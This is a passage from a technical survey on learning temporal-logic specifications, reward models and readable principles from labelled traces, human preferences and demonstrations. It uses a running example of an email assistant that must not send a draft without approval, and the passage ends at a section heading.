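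Bolt's formulas were also smaller than Scarlet's on average. Bathie and colleagues count repeated parts each time they occur, so the assistant's intended rule has size 12 by their measure. Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas larger than size 15.

A tool solves a task here by finding a formula that separates the given traces. Most of the tasks came from a known formula, but the tool did not have to recover it. These results show that the search is now fast enough for many practical samples, but they do not measure how often the tool finds the intended rule.

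### Wrong labels

A single mislabelled trace can make every short formula inconsistent with the data. One remedy is to allow some mistakes and minimise the loss, the share of traces that the formula misclassifies. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) does this with MaxSAT, a version of satisfiability in which a solution must meet every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as possible. Neider and Roy explain that the constraints describing a well-formed formula stay hard, while the requirement to classify each trace correctly becomes soft. An earlier learner, SAT-DT, often ran out of time in the 2021 paper's tests, especially when the data contained 5% noise. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), an overview of this work, covers similar methods for STL.

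A learner that tolerates errors may dismiss an unusual trace that is correctly labelled. On the assistant's five traces, F a misclassifies only "e a e s", so its loss is 0.2. A learner that accepts that loss would stop at F a and treat "e a e s" as noise, even though it is the only example showing that an edit cancels an earlier approval. Tolerance also can't help when wrong labels fit a simple rule. If someone marked "e a e s" as good by mistake, F a would fit all five labels.

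### Positive traces only

Bad traces are often unavailable, for example when collecting them would mean letting a self-driving car hit pedestrians. But with good traces alone, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which accepts every trace. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) therefore look for the strongest formula within a size limit. It must accept all the good traces, and no other formula within the limit may do so while accepting strictly fewer traces overall.

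The algorithms start from "true" and repeatedly search for a narrower formula. They create artificial negative traces to guide the search, and stop when no narrower formula fits within the limit.

Several formulas can be equally strong, with none implying another. With a limit of two subformulas, e ("the first event is an edit"), F a ("an approval happens") and F s ("a sending happens") all hold on the assistant's good traces, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. With a higher limit, the learner can combine such facts, but it can also learn the accidental rules from the previous section, such as "the last event is a sending". The user has to choose the size limit, which controls how much the learner generalises.

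Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 good traces from each of 12 known formulas and tried to recover the formulas from those traces. The better of their two LTL algorithms found a formula at least as specific as the original in 5 of the 12 cases, and the other did so in 3. The better one limited the length of the traces it used to compare formulas, because the length bound needed for a full guarantee grows doubly exponentially with formula size. The formulas learned from simulated drone flights included "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle".

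### Thresholds and time limits

LTL can express that one event comes after another, but not how long afterwards. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals and numerical comparisons, so a learner has to find numbers as well as a formula. According to Neider and Roy, most STL miners either assume the formula has a particular form or search only for the time intervals in a given formula. A few search for formulas of any form. Bathie and colleagues list applications including car transmissions, assisted ventilation in intensive care and heart recordings.

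Suppose the office wants to rule out approvals given before anyone could have read the draft. It could use the STL template "no approval during the first c minutes after the assistant shows the draft". If approvals came after 4, 9 and 30 minutes in the good traces and after 1 minute in a bad one, any c above 1 and up to 4 separates them. The labels fit 2 minutes and 4 minutes equally well. A learner could choose the strictest value that fits the good traces, or a value in the middle of the gap, but either choice would be the learner's rather than the office's.

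Researchers can reuse LTL tools for some of these problems. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) studies a logic that adds whole-number time limits to LTL. It reduces mining these timed formulas to an easier, untimed problem.

### Constraints on the formula

Users sometimes know something about the rule they want without knowing the full rule. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2024) lets them add constraints on the formula alongside the examples. Its tool translates the problem into MaxSAT, and it performed better than or competitively with leading LTL learners. For the assistant, a designer might require a formula beginning with G(e → …), since the rule is about what may happen after an edit. That would exclude (F a) U s but not G(e → F a), so the designer would still need the trace "e s a" or a tighter constraint.

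### Rules about changing data

Before an LTL learner can learn from traces of a robot on a grid, a person must define predicates such as "the robot is in a hole". *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this work by using Temporal Stream Logic (TSL), which can also describe how variables change. The paper defines a version of TSL for finite traces.

The method first looks for functions that explain each change in the data, such as "add 1 to x". It starts with a separate function for every change and merges them wherever one function explains several changes. It then rewrites each trace as a sequence of updates and comparisons between variables, and passes the result to Bolt. Finally, another program builds a controller that obeys the mined formula.

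In the game FrozenLake, a player must cross a grid without falling into holes. The smallest separating formula was often just "eventually reach the goal", which did not require a controller built from it to avoid the holes. The researchers therefore mine two formulas, a liveness formula F ψ and a safety formula G φ. This helps with the problem seen in the assistant's traces, but the user must know that the task has both parts.

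The safety formula could still be wrong. From two good and two bad traces, the method learned "never move up", and the controller went straight down and fell into a hole. After that run was added as a bad trace, the new rule covered two of the three holes, and the controller fell into the third. With one more bad trace, the rule covered all three. Learning from such failures is acceptable in a game but would not be for an assistant that sends real emails.

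Kouteili and colleagues then compared the method with three ways of imitating good play: a learned probabilistic automaton, a neural network and a decision tree. Each method played 50 test games.

| Game | Mined specification | Best imitation method |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, varied boards | 50 wins from 24 traces | 42 wins from 1,000 traces |
| CliffWalking, trained on varied boards | 50 wins | 50 wins |
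| CliffWalking, trained on one board | 17 wins | 22 wins |

The mined rules worked on new FrozenLake boards because they compare the player's position with the holes' positions rather than referring to particular squares. In CliffWalking, where the player must go round a cliff, training on a single board with a cliff one row high produced a rule that fitted only cliffs of that height. More traces from the same board did not help.

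The comparison isn't entirely even. Only the mining method received bad traces as well as good ones, but it had to discover the list of possible actions, which the imitation methods were given. In blackjack, the researchers had to supply constants such as 17, the total at which a player should stop taking cards, because the method could compare variables but not identify important numbers.

### Systems that behave randomly

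A single trace is weak evidence about a system that behaves randomly, since even a good policy sometimes fails. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) instead learn from Markov chains, which are complete models of a system's states and the probabilities of moving between them. The learned rules put limits on probabilities. For example, P>0.9[F *a*] means that *a* eventually happens with probability above 0.9.

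The tool PriTL enumerates LTL formulas and calculates the probability of each one in every chain. If a formula's lowest probability among the good chains exceeds its highest among the bad ones by more than a set margin (0.05 in the experiments), PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. Otherwise it keeps searching, and it can also combine formulas with "and" and "or".

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on policies for a slippery version of FrozenLake. The good policies had learned to reach a campsite and avoid holes, while the bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL took 1.77 seconds to return P>0.76[G ¬h], which means "avoid holes with a probability above 0.76". It left out the campsite because both groups reached it. The formula correctly describes how the policies differ, but an agent could satisfy it by finding a safe square and staying there.

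In another test, the good policies reliably carried out the task "visit a, then b", and the bad ones did so less often. Given 10 chains, PriTL learned only that visiting b was likely. With more chains, it learned that both visits were likely but still did not learn their order.

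## How does preference-based reward learning recover intent, and can its result be read?

Most of the formula learners described so far need somebody to decide whether each trace is acceptable. In preference-based reward learning, people only have to compare pieces of behaviour. Earlier researchers had tried the method on simpler tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they used it to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

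### From comparisons to a policy

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total score from the reward model.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far.

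The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. Let R(A) be the reward model's total score for clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model gives the email assistant's trace "e a s" a score of 2 and the unapproved sending "e s" a score of 0. The predicted probability that a person prefers "e a s" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the difference is still 2. Chess ratings work in the same way, since only the gap between two players predicts who will win.

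Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the compared pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)].

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and both are ½ if the person called the clips equal. The pair adds −log 0.88, or 0.13, to the loss if the person chooses "e a s", and 2.13 if the person chooses "e s". When people choose the approved sending in 88% of such comparisons, a gap of 2 gives the lowest loss. Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction here to 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

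With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Nobody had a reward function for the backflip mentioned earlier, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

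When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training reduces this kind of over-optimisation.

For a language model, the two pieces of behaviour are usually two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. A response's score then depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was.

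### Preferences, rubrics and written principles in current use

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes learning from human choices, as in RLHF, as the main approach to aligning the most advanced AI systems. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response) the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. It also cites reports that models followed instructions better when trained on rubrics than on preferences.

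Developers can also start from written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model revises its own responses to follow a list of principles called a constitution. A language model then compares pairs of responses using the same principles, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons. The principles are readable, but they still influence the final model through preferences and training.

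These descriptions come from academic papers, not from the laboratories' accounts of their current practice. They show which methods are standard, but not how much any one laboratory relies on each.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even unlimited comparisons may not determine a single reward function, in which case statisticians call the reward function partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible for several kinds of data.

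As a small example, the table shows two reward functions for the email assistant. Both are for runs that end when it sends the draft, with no discounting.

| Event | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves an unapproved draft | 0 | 5 |
| An edit cancels an approval | 0 | −5 |
| The assistant sends an approved draft | 2 | −3 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The trace "e a s" gets 2 from the plain reward and 5 − 3 = 2 from the shaped one. The bad trace "e a e s" gets 0 from both, since its shaped total is 5 − 5. The totals agree on every complete run, so the two functions can't be distinguished by comparing complete runs. But someone who read the shaped reward line by line might conclude that the office values approval for its own sake and dislikes sending approved emails.

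Potential shaping turns the plain reward into the shaped one. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is 1, and the potential is 5 while the draft has approval and 0 otherwise. The additions cancel over a complete run.

Skalse and colleagues prove how much each kind of comparison leaves open, assuming infinite data:

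- Suppose people compare complete runs and make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Their choices then determine the reward except for potential shaping (with equal potentials at all starting states) and the rewards of transitions that no run can reach.
- If people also compare fragments of any length, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain open. For instance, people could compare "e a" with "e". The plain reward predicts an even split, while the shaped reward predicts that 99% will choose "e a".
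- If people never make errors, their choices reveal less. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number now changes nothing either, and in some environments even more rewards fit.

Errors help because their frequency shows how far apart two scores are, while choices without errors show only which score is higher. This works only if people make errors exactly as the formula assumes, which is unlikely.

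Often the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so an agent trained perfectly on either of the assistant's rewards would behave equally well. But knowing only the order of outcomes is a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one reward scores three outcomes 0, 1 and 10, and another scores them 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5, which is better than the middle outcome under the first reward and worse under the second.

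A change of environment can also expose the ambiguity. If nobody could withdraw an approval during training, any reward for sending after a withdrawal fits the comparisons. The assistant's behaviour in an office that allows withdrawals then depends on the learner's built-in tendencies rather than the data. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for inverse reinforcement learning. When rewards depend on the next state, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can take any expected values wherever an action has different effects in the new environment.

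### The objection that nobody can read a reward model

Real datasets are finite, and two responses can differ in thousands of ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. The student probably chose Brown for its small classes, and surely not because it comes first alphabetically. But a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. If the model learns a bad reason, its users cannot see or correct the mistake, because the reason is spread across a neural network's weights.

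In reply, several groups of researchers have tried to extract readable principles from the same choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a constitution of at most n principles with which a language model can best reproduce a set of human choices. Their method (ICAI) has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair of responses and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
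2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles from different pairs.
3. The program keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that seldom apply or do not help, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

To test the result, the researchers give the constitution to a language model and ask it to judge new pairs. Ordinary data makes this test hard to interpret, because a modern language model already predicts many human choices without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot responses, GPT-4o did about equally well with and without one. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, so the model had to apply principles that contradict its usual judgments. With a constitution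 learned from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without it, which shows that the constitution carried information the model used. However, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

ICAI also revealed questionable habits in how people chose between responses. On AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of pairs and matched the human choice in 73% of those. In two other datasets, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to nearly all pairs and matched the human choice about 57% of the time.

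Findeis and colleagues warn that such principles correlate with the choices but may not have caused them, and that several different constitutions can explain the same data equally well. They also suggest that a reward model may be better when accuracy matters most, because a short list loses detail. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found that when principles are proposed one pair at a time, many describe only the pair they came from. Its remedy includes keeping the most central principle in each group instead of a random one.

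### A list of principles is not yet a decision rule

A constitution with one principle favouring accurate responses and another favouring short ones does not settle which response should win when the longer one is more accurate. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this gap matters by running ICAI with six language models on three datasets and combining the principles' votes in several ways. It also tests ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples of their successes and failures. The table shows the average share of unseen human choices that each combination reproduced. Guessing would give 50%.

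| How the principles are combined | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the constitution and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the same ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs, and ICAI+ raised this to 78%. Some of the language model's advantage with ICAI therefore probably came from its own preferences rather than from the constitution. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the trees did poorly partly because small trees cannot count votes. A decision tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of 29 principles exactly.

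Different language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both classed an ICAI principle as applicable to a pair of responses, they agreed about 72% of the time on which response it favoured. When a single model repeated the task, it gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Someone who reads and approves a constitution may therefore be approving a different rule from the one another model will apply.

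### Features, reasons and edits

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between responses instead of asking a language model to guess reasons. The method converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes its input using only a few features at a time, is trained on the results. It learns 32 features, each a recurring difference between responses, and about four are active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature, for example "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

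They compared these features with a reward model of about three billion parameters on seven datasets. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers put the features' gain over guessing at 67% of the reward model's. The comparison excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. The readable description therefore captures most of the predictable signal on subjective questions but misses a substantial part.

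The features were precise enough to repair a dataset. In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 labels where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels, and its other abilities did not decline.

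A feature's name does not always explain the preference, though. In another dataset, responses that stressed environmental sustainability did much worse. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

Asking people for their reasons removes some of this guesswork. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" to a chatbot. An annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification, objecting to the other's dismissive tone. From the choice alone, one might have inferred a principle in favour of detail. The paper's method, Grounded Constitutional AI, derives principles from such written reasons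 and adds others from people's general statements about how AI should behave.

In a direct comparison, 41 of 51 people preferred its constitution to one from ICAI for their own use. The written reasons may not explain this preference, because many participants mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and these themes were much more common in the general statements than in the reasons. Another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, showed no significant overall preference between the two sets.

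Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct the inferences directly. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in a domain, such as films, and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth". The program then fits a Bradley–Terry model using only those dimensions. After each choice, it shows the person what it has inferred, which they can remove or change.

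About 900 people made 20 choices each, half judging moral dilemmas and half choosing films. Using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised the accuracy of predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people remove wrong inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. The film participants still clearly preferred the summaries based on their corrections, so people's approval of a readable summary is weak evidence that it describes their preferences more accurately. The researchers have not yet tested the method with people on chatbot responses, where the dimensions covered much less of the variation.

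### Learning rubrics from preferences

Other researchers use extracted criteria to train or replace the reward model. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates two kinds of criteria from preference pairs: hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which cover broader qualities such as sound reasoning. It keeps a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the human choice. Because this filter guarantees that every remaining rubric fits the data it came from, that fit is weak evidence of how the rubric would perform on new pairs.

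*Auto-Rubric* (2025) replaces the reward model's learned weights with a set of written criteria. It derives criteria from individual pairs, as ICAI does, then selects a small set that covers as many different considerations as possible. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns weights for a shared bank of criteria. For each criterion, a language model decides whether each response passes and which response is better, and the method converts these judgements into a score between −1.25 and 1.25. It then fits a small set of weights that separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones by as wide a margin as possible. The weights determine how to combine the criteria, which a plain constitution leaves unspecified, but a language model still has to interpret each criterion.

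Agreement with human choices can also make a rubric look better than it is. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that a list of twenty criteria may apply to only 3% of prompts, or may measure one quality in twenty ways. In its audit of four preference datasets, a rubric based on a task description and no preference data predicted 68.2% of choices. A similar score for an extracted rubric therefore does not prove that it captured anything particular to those annotators.

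Language models judge much more accurately with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they write themselves. In *RubricBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 judged 38.8% of cases correctly without a rubric and 57.8% with its own. Across the models tested, switching from self-written to human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. This suggests that the models could apply good criteria but had trouble working out what the criteria should be.

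### How this compares with specification mining

Like Daikon and Texada, ICAI generates many candidate rules and tests each one against the data. Clifford and colleagues score a principle by its coverage (the share of pairs it applies to) and its accuracy (the share of those pairs where it matches the human choice). These play much the same role as support potential and confidence in a log. They also have the same weakness, since a principle favouring long responses can score well even if nobody intended it.

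These methods, however, learn from a judge's preferences, which are only relative. If the assistant sends two unapproved emails and the judge picks the more polite one, the data don't show that both were unacceptable.

The judge can also express a preference only about something that differs between the two items in a pair. Movva and colleagues call such differences measurable preferences. The extracted principles can only be about these differences, much as a mined formula can only use the terms in its vocabulary. If judges see only finished emails, no number of comparisons will produce a principle about approval. The developers would have to show the judges the traces as well.

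The rules also combine differently. Sending an unapproved email breaks the assistant's rule however good the email is. When principles are combined by majority vote, however, "prefer the email that a person approved" can lose to "prefer the shorter email" and "prefer the more polite email". An office that wanted to make approval compulsory would have to take that principle out of the vote and enforce it separately.

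Ordinary language can describe qualities for which nobody has defined a predicate, such as a considerate tone, but a person or model has to interpret the words each time. By contrast, every correct checker gives the same verdict when it applies the assistant's temporal formula to "e a e s". Some extracted criteria could be made equally definite. A hard rule such as "use at most 200 words" needs only a word counter.

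## How can demonstrations teach a rule instead of a reward?

A person can give a demonstration just by doing the task, without having to judge behaviour as they would when labelling or comparing it. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists learning from examples as one of two main ways to get a temporal specification for a robot. The other is for someone to supply it, for instance as a formula or in structured English.

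Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, and assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise an unknown reward, usually one that adds up over the states in a trace. The learner looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, but many functions fit. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that a reward of 0 in every state makes every demonstration optimal. Maximum-entropy methods therefore choose the least certain prediction of behaviour that still matches the demonstrations' statistics, such as the average distance from an obstacle. In a deterministic environment, this makes a trace's probability proportional to exp R, where R is its total reward, so one more unit of reward makes a trace about 2.7 times as likely.

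### Scoring rules against random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply the maximum-entropy idea to yes-or-no rules. For each candidate rule, they compare p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, with q, the probability that an agent choosing its actions at random would satisfy it. If the demonstrator was trying to follow the rule, p should be well above q.

Suppose we know only that the demonstrator satisfies the rule with probability p. The least committed prediction then starts from random behaviour and rescales it. Each trace that satisfies the rule becomes p/q times as likely, and each trace that violates it becomes (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiplying these factors over N demonstrations gives exp(N · D), where

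D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the demonstrator's success rate is from the random agent's. It is also large when the demonstrator satisfies a rule much less often than chance, so the researchers add the condition that p must be at least q. They treat all candidates as equally likely beforehand. The posterior, meaning the probability of a rule given the demonstrations, is then approximately

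Pr(rule | demonstrations) ∝ exp(N · D) if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise.

If ten demonstrations all satisfy a rule, the score N · D is 10 ln(1/q), where q is the probability that random behaviour satisfies the rule. The score is about 23.0 for a rule with q = 0.1 and about 1.05 for a rule with q = 0.9. Because the posterior uses the exponential of the score, the first rule is about 3.5 billion times as probable as the second. The trivial rule "true" has q = 1 and scores 0, so this method can discard it without any bad traces.

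The email assistant's three good traces, "e a s", "e e a s" and "e a e a s", can serve as demonstrations. Suppose each event in random behaviour is equally likely to be an edit, an approval or a send, and a run stops at the first send.

| Candidate rule | q | Score from three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends with a sending | 1 | 0 |
| There are at most two edits | 7/8 | 0.40 |
| An approval happens (F a) | 1/2 | 2.08 |
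| The first event is an edit | 1/3 | 3.30 |
| No sending without an approval since the last edit | 1/3 | 3.30 |
| The run is one of the three recorded traces | 13/243 | 8.78 |

The first rule gets no credit because every run in this environment ends with a send. But the intended rule only ties with "the first event is an edit", and a rule that just lists the recorded traces scores higher than both. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that, in general, when nested rules accept the same demonstrations, the strictest one scores highest. Whoever chooses the candidates therefore has to leave out rules that merely list the data, much as SAT-based learners limit the size of a formula.

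### Learning one rule and adding it to another

In one experiment, a robot moves around a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. It already has the rule "reach a charging tile and avoid lava". A person gives five demonstrations to teach it a second rule, that it must dry off before charging if it has been in water. A small grammar generates 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava".

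Calculating q is the slow part, so the program uses the implications between rules to do it less often. It works from stricter rules to looser ones and skips any rule that accepts no more demonstrations than a stricter neighbour. It calculated q for only 172 candidates and finished in about 95 seconds. The winning rule is that whenever the robot charges after being in water, it has not touched water since it last stood on a drying tile. This is exactly the intended rule, and it resembles the main part of the assistant's rule, with water in place of an edit, drying in place of an approval and charging in place of sending.

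The researchers then joined the new rule to the old one with "and" and checked that the robot could satisfy both, which shows that learned rules can combine cleanly. They argue that separately learned rewards don't combine so easily, but they did not test an agent on a sum of rewards, so the experiment doesn't measure how often added rewards go wrong. The failure they demonstrate involves a single learned reward, described earlier, which led an agent through lava after they removed a charging tile. The discount factor was 0.69, so a reward ten steps away counted for only about 2% of its value, and a short path through lava could outscore a long safe one.

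A pool of 930 candidates is also small. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) says a key difficulty is searching a huge, often infinite, set of candidates. Its method breaks the problem into a series of easier ones with labelled examples, for which tools already exist. One such problem is finding a small automaton that accepts some traces and rejects others.

### Demonstrators who try and fail

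The 2018 scoring method works only if actions have predictable results or the demonstrator fixes every action in advance. Otherwise its predictions are too optimistic, because they let the demonstrator's choices depend on events that haven't happened yet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give the example of an agent crossing a grid in a downward wind. The 2018 method would underestimate the chance that the wind blows the agent off course, so it would not predict that the agent corrects its path.

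Their 2019 method uses maximum *causal* entropy, under which each predicted action depends only on what has happened so far. A simple implementation would have to consider every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of a run. The method instead stores the possibilities in a compact diagram whose size grows at most linearly with that length. In the windy grid, the agent tries to reach a yellow tile and avoid red ones but fails because of the wind. An observer who knows about the wind can still infer the task from the agent's choices.

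Kasenberg and Scheutz tested how much those choices matter. They measure how badly a trace breaks a formula by its violation cost. This is the smallest number of steps to delete so that the rest satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. For example, "e a e s" has an undiscounted cost of 1 under the assistant's rule, since deleting the sending is enough. This measure can distinguish a demonstrator who slips once from one who ignores the rule throughout.

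The program searches for formulas that are short and that the demonstrator violates much less than a random agent would. It uses genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of 100 formulas. The program returns every formula that no other formula in the run beats on both criteria, and the designer chooses among them.

In one test, an agent tried to satisfy "always be in the good state". Its only useful action, "try", succeeded 1% of the time. The agent reached the good state once in three ten-step demonstrations. When the program compared formulas using only the states, 18 of 20 runs returned "always false", a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it also used the actions, which showed that the agent kept trying, all 20 runs found the true formula.

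The second test had a cleaning robot whose true rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. All 20 runs of the program instead returned "the room is always clean". The room was never clean in the demonstrations, but the program returned this formula because the robot's actions made sense as an attempt to clean it. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that this shorter formula may describe the behaviour better, since it leads to identical traces. However, it gives a goal while the true rule gives a procedure, so the two could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

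This search took about nine hours in a world with 77 states, and the researchers consider it impractical for much larger ones. They also expect that inverse reinforcement learning would find a suitable reward faster in both tests.

### Bayesian inference over templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, make the search smaller by fixing the form of the formula. Every candidate joins three kinds of clause with "and":

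- a condition always holds, such as "stay away from this obstacle";
- a subtask eventually happens, if it is required in this run;
- one subtask does not happen until another has happened.

Their prior, which assigns each formula a probability before any data is seen, includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8 and orders the subtasks at random. One version puts all subtasks in a single chain, another allows several independent chains, and a third allows branching trees.

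The likelihood measures how well a formula explains a demonstration. A formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes every clause true. Shah and colleagues treat all combinations as equally likely by chance, so a demonstration gets a likelihood proportional to 2ⁿ if it satisfies the whole formula, and a very small value instead of zero if it violates it. With ten demonstrations, adding a clause that they all satisfy multiplies a formula's likelihood by 1,024. This is the same as scoring rules against random behaviour, assuming q is 1/2 for every clause.

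The researchers compared this with a simpler likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same credit. The simpler version favoured short, uninformative formulas that all the demonstrations happened to satisfy.

They then asked six people to set a dinner table while avoiding a centrepiece, and recorded 71 demonstrations. The true rule required the large plate to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The researchers measured agreement as the number of clauses shared by the learned and true formulas, divided by the number that appeared in either, and report over 90% agreement on both this task and simulated navigation. With the prior that allows several chains, the true formula was among the five most probable in every dinner-table test. With the prior that allows trees, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon. The participants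 had done this in all but four demonstrations, although nobody had asked them to, and the program's tolerance for mistakes let it treat this habit as a requirement.

The original model, from *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), learned only from good demonstrations. The 2019 version can also learn from bad ones. The researchers applied it to 24 simulated air-combat missions that an expert had marked as meeting or failing each of three objectives. On missions held back for testing, its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for neural networks. The comparison is weak because the networks always predicted the most common outcome.

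People could at least inspect the formulas. For the objective "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft", the learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which often happened in missions that met the objective but wasn't part of it. Someone who knows the objective can see the mistake and delete the clause.

### Preferring formulas whose parts all matter

*LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2023) ranks formulas by a score instead of a probability. The score is meant to be high when a formula is simple and all its parts help to explain the traces. One discount factor reduces the score by 20% for each layer of operators, and a second divides the credit for an event by about 2.7 for each step before it. For the assistant, F a scores 0.29 on "e a s", where the approval is the second event, and 0.11 on "e e a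 s", where it is the third.

The tool searches only formulas built from "always", "eventually" and the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Without "until", these formulas cannot express "no sending before approval" in general. The tool could find G(e → F a), but that formula allows approval to come after sending.

To test the tool, Afzal and colleagues generated 1,000 good and 1,000 bad traces in a 10 × 10 grid for each formula. They compared a policy that follows the learned formula with one that follows the true formula. The average error was 0.031 for their constraint solver, 0.037 for a faster greedy search, and 0.112 for Neider and Gavran's SAT-based tool, which looks for the smallest consistent formula. The greedy search used about 200 times as much data as the other two, which would have run out of time on the full set.

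The researchers generated the good traces from random movement restricted to obey the true formula, so no demonstrator was trying to do anything efficiently. The experiment therefore tests learning from labelled examples, although the paper presents it as inverse reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how well the tool would work given a person's habits or mistakes.

### Errors in the recording

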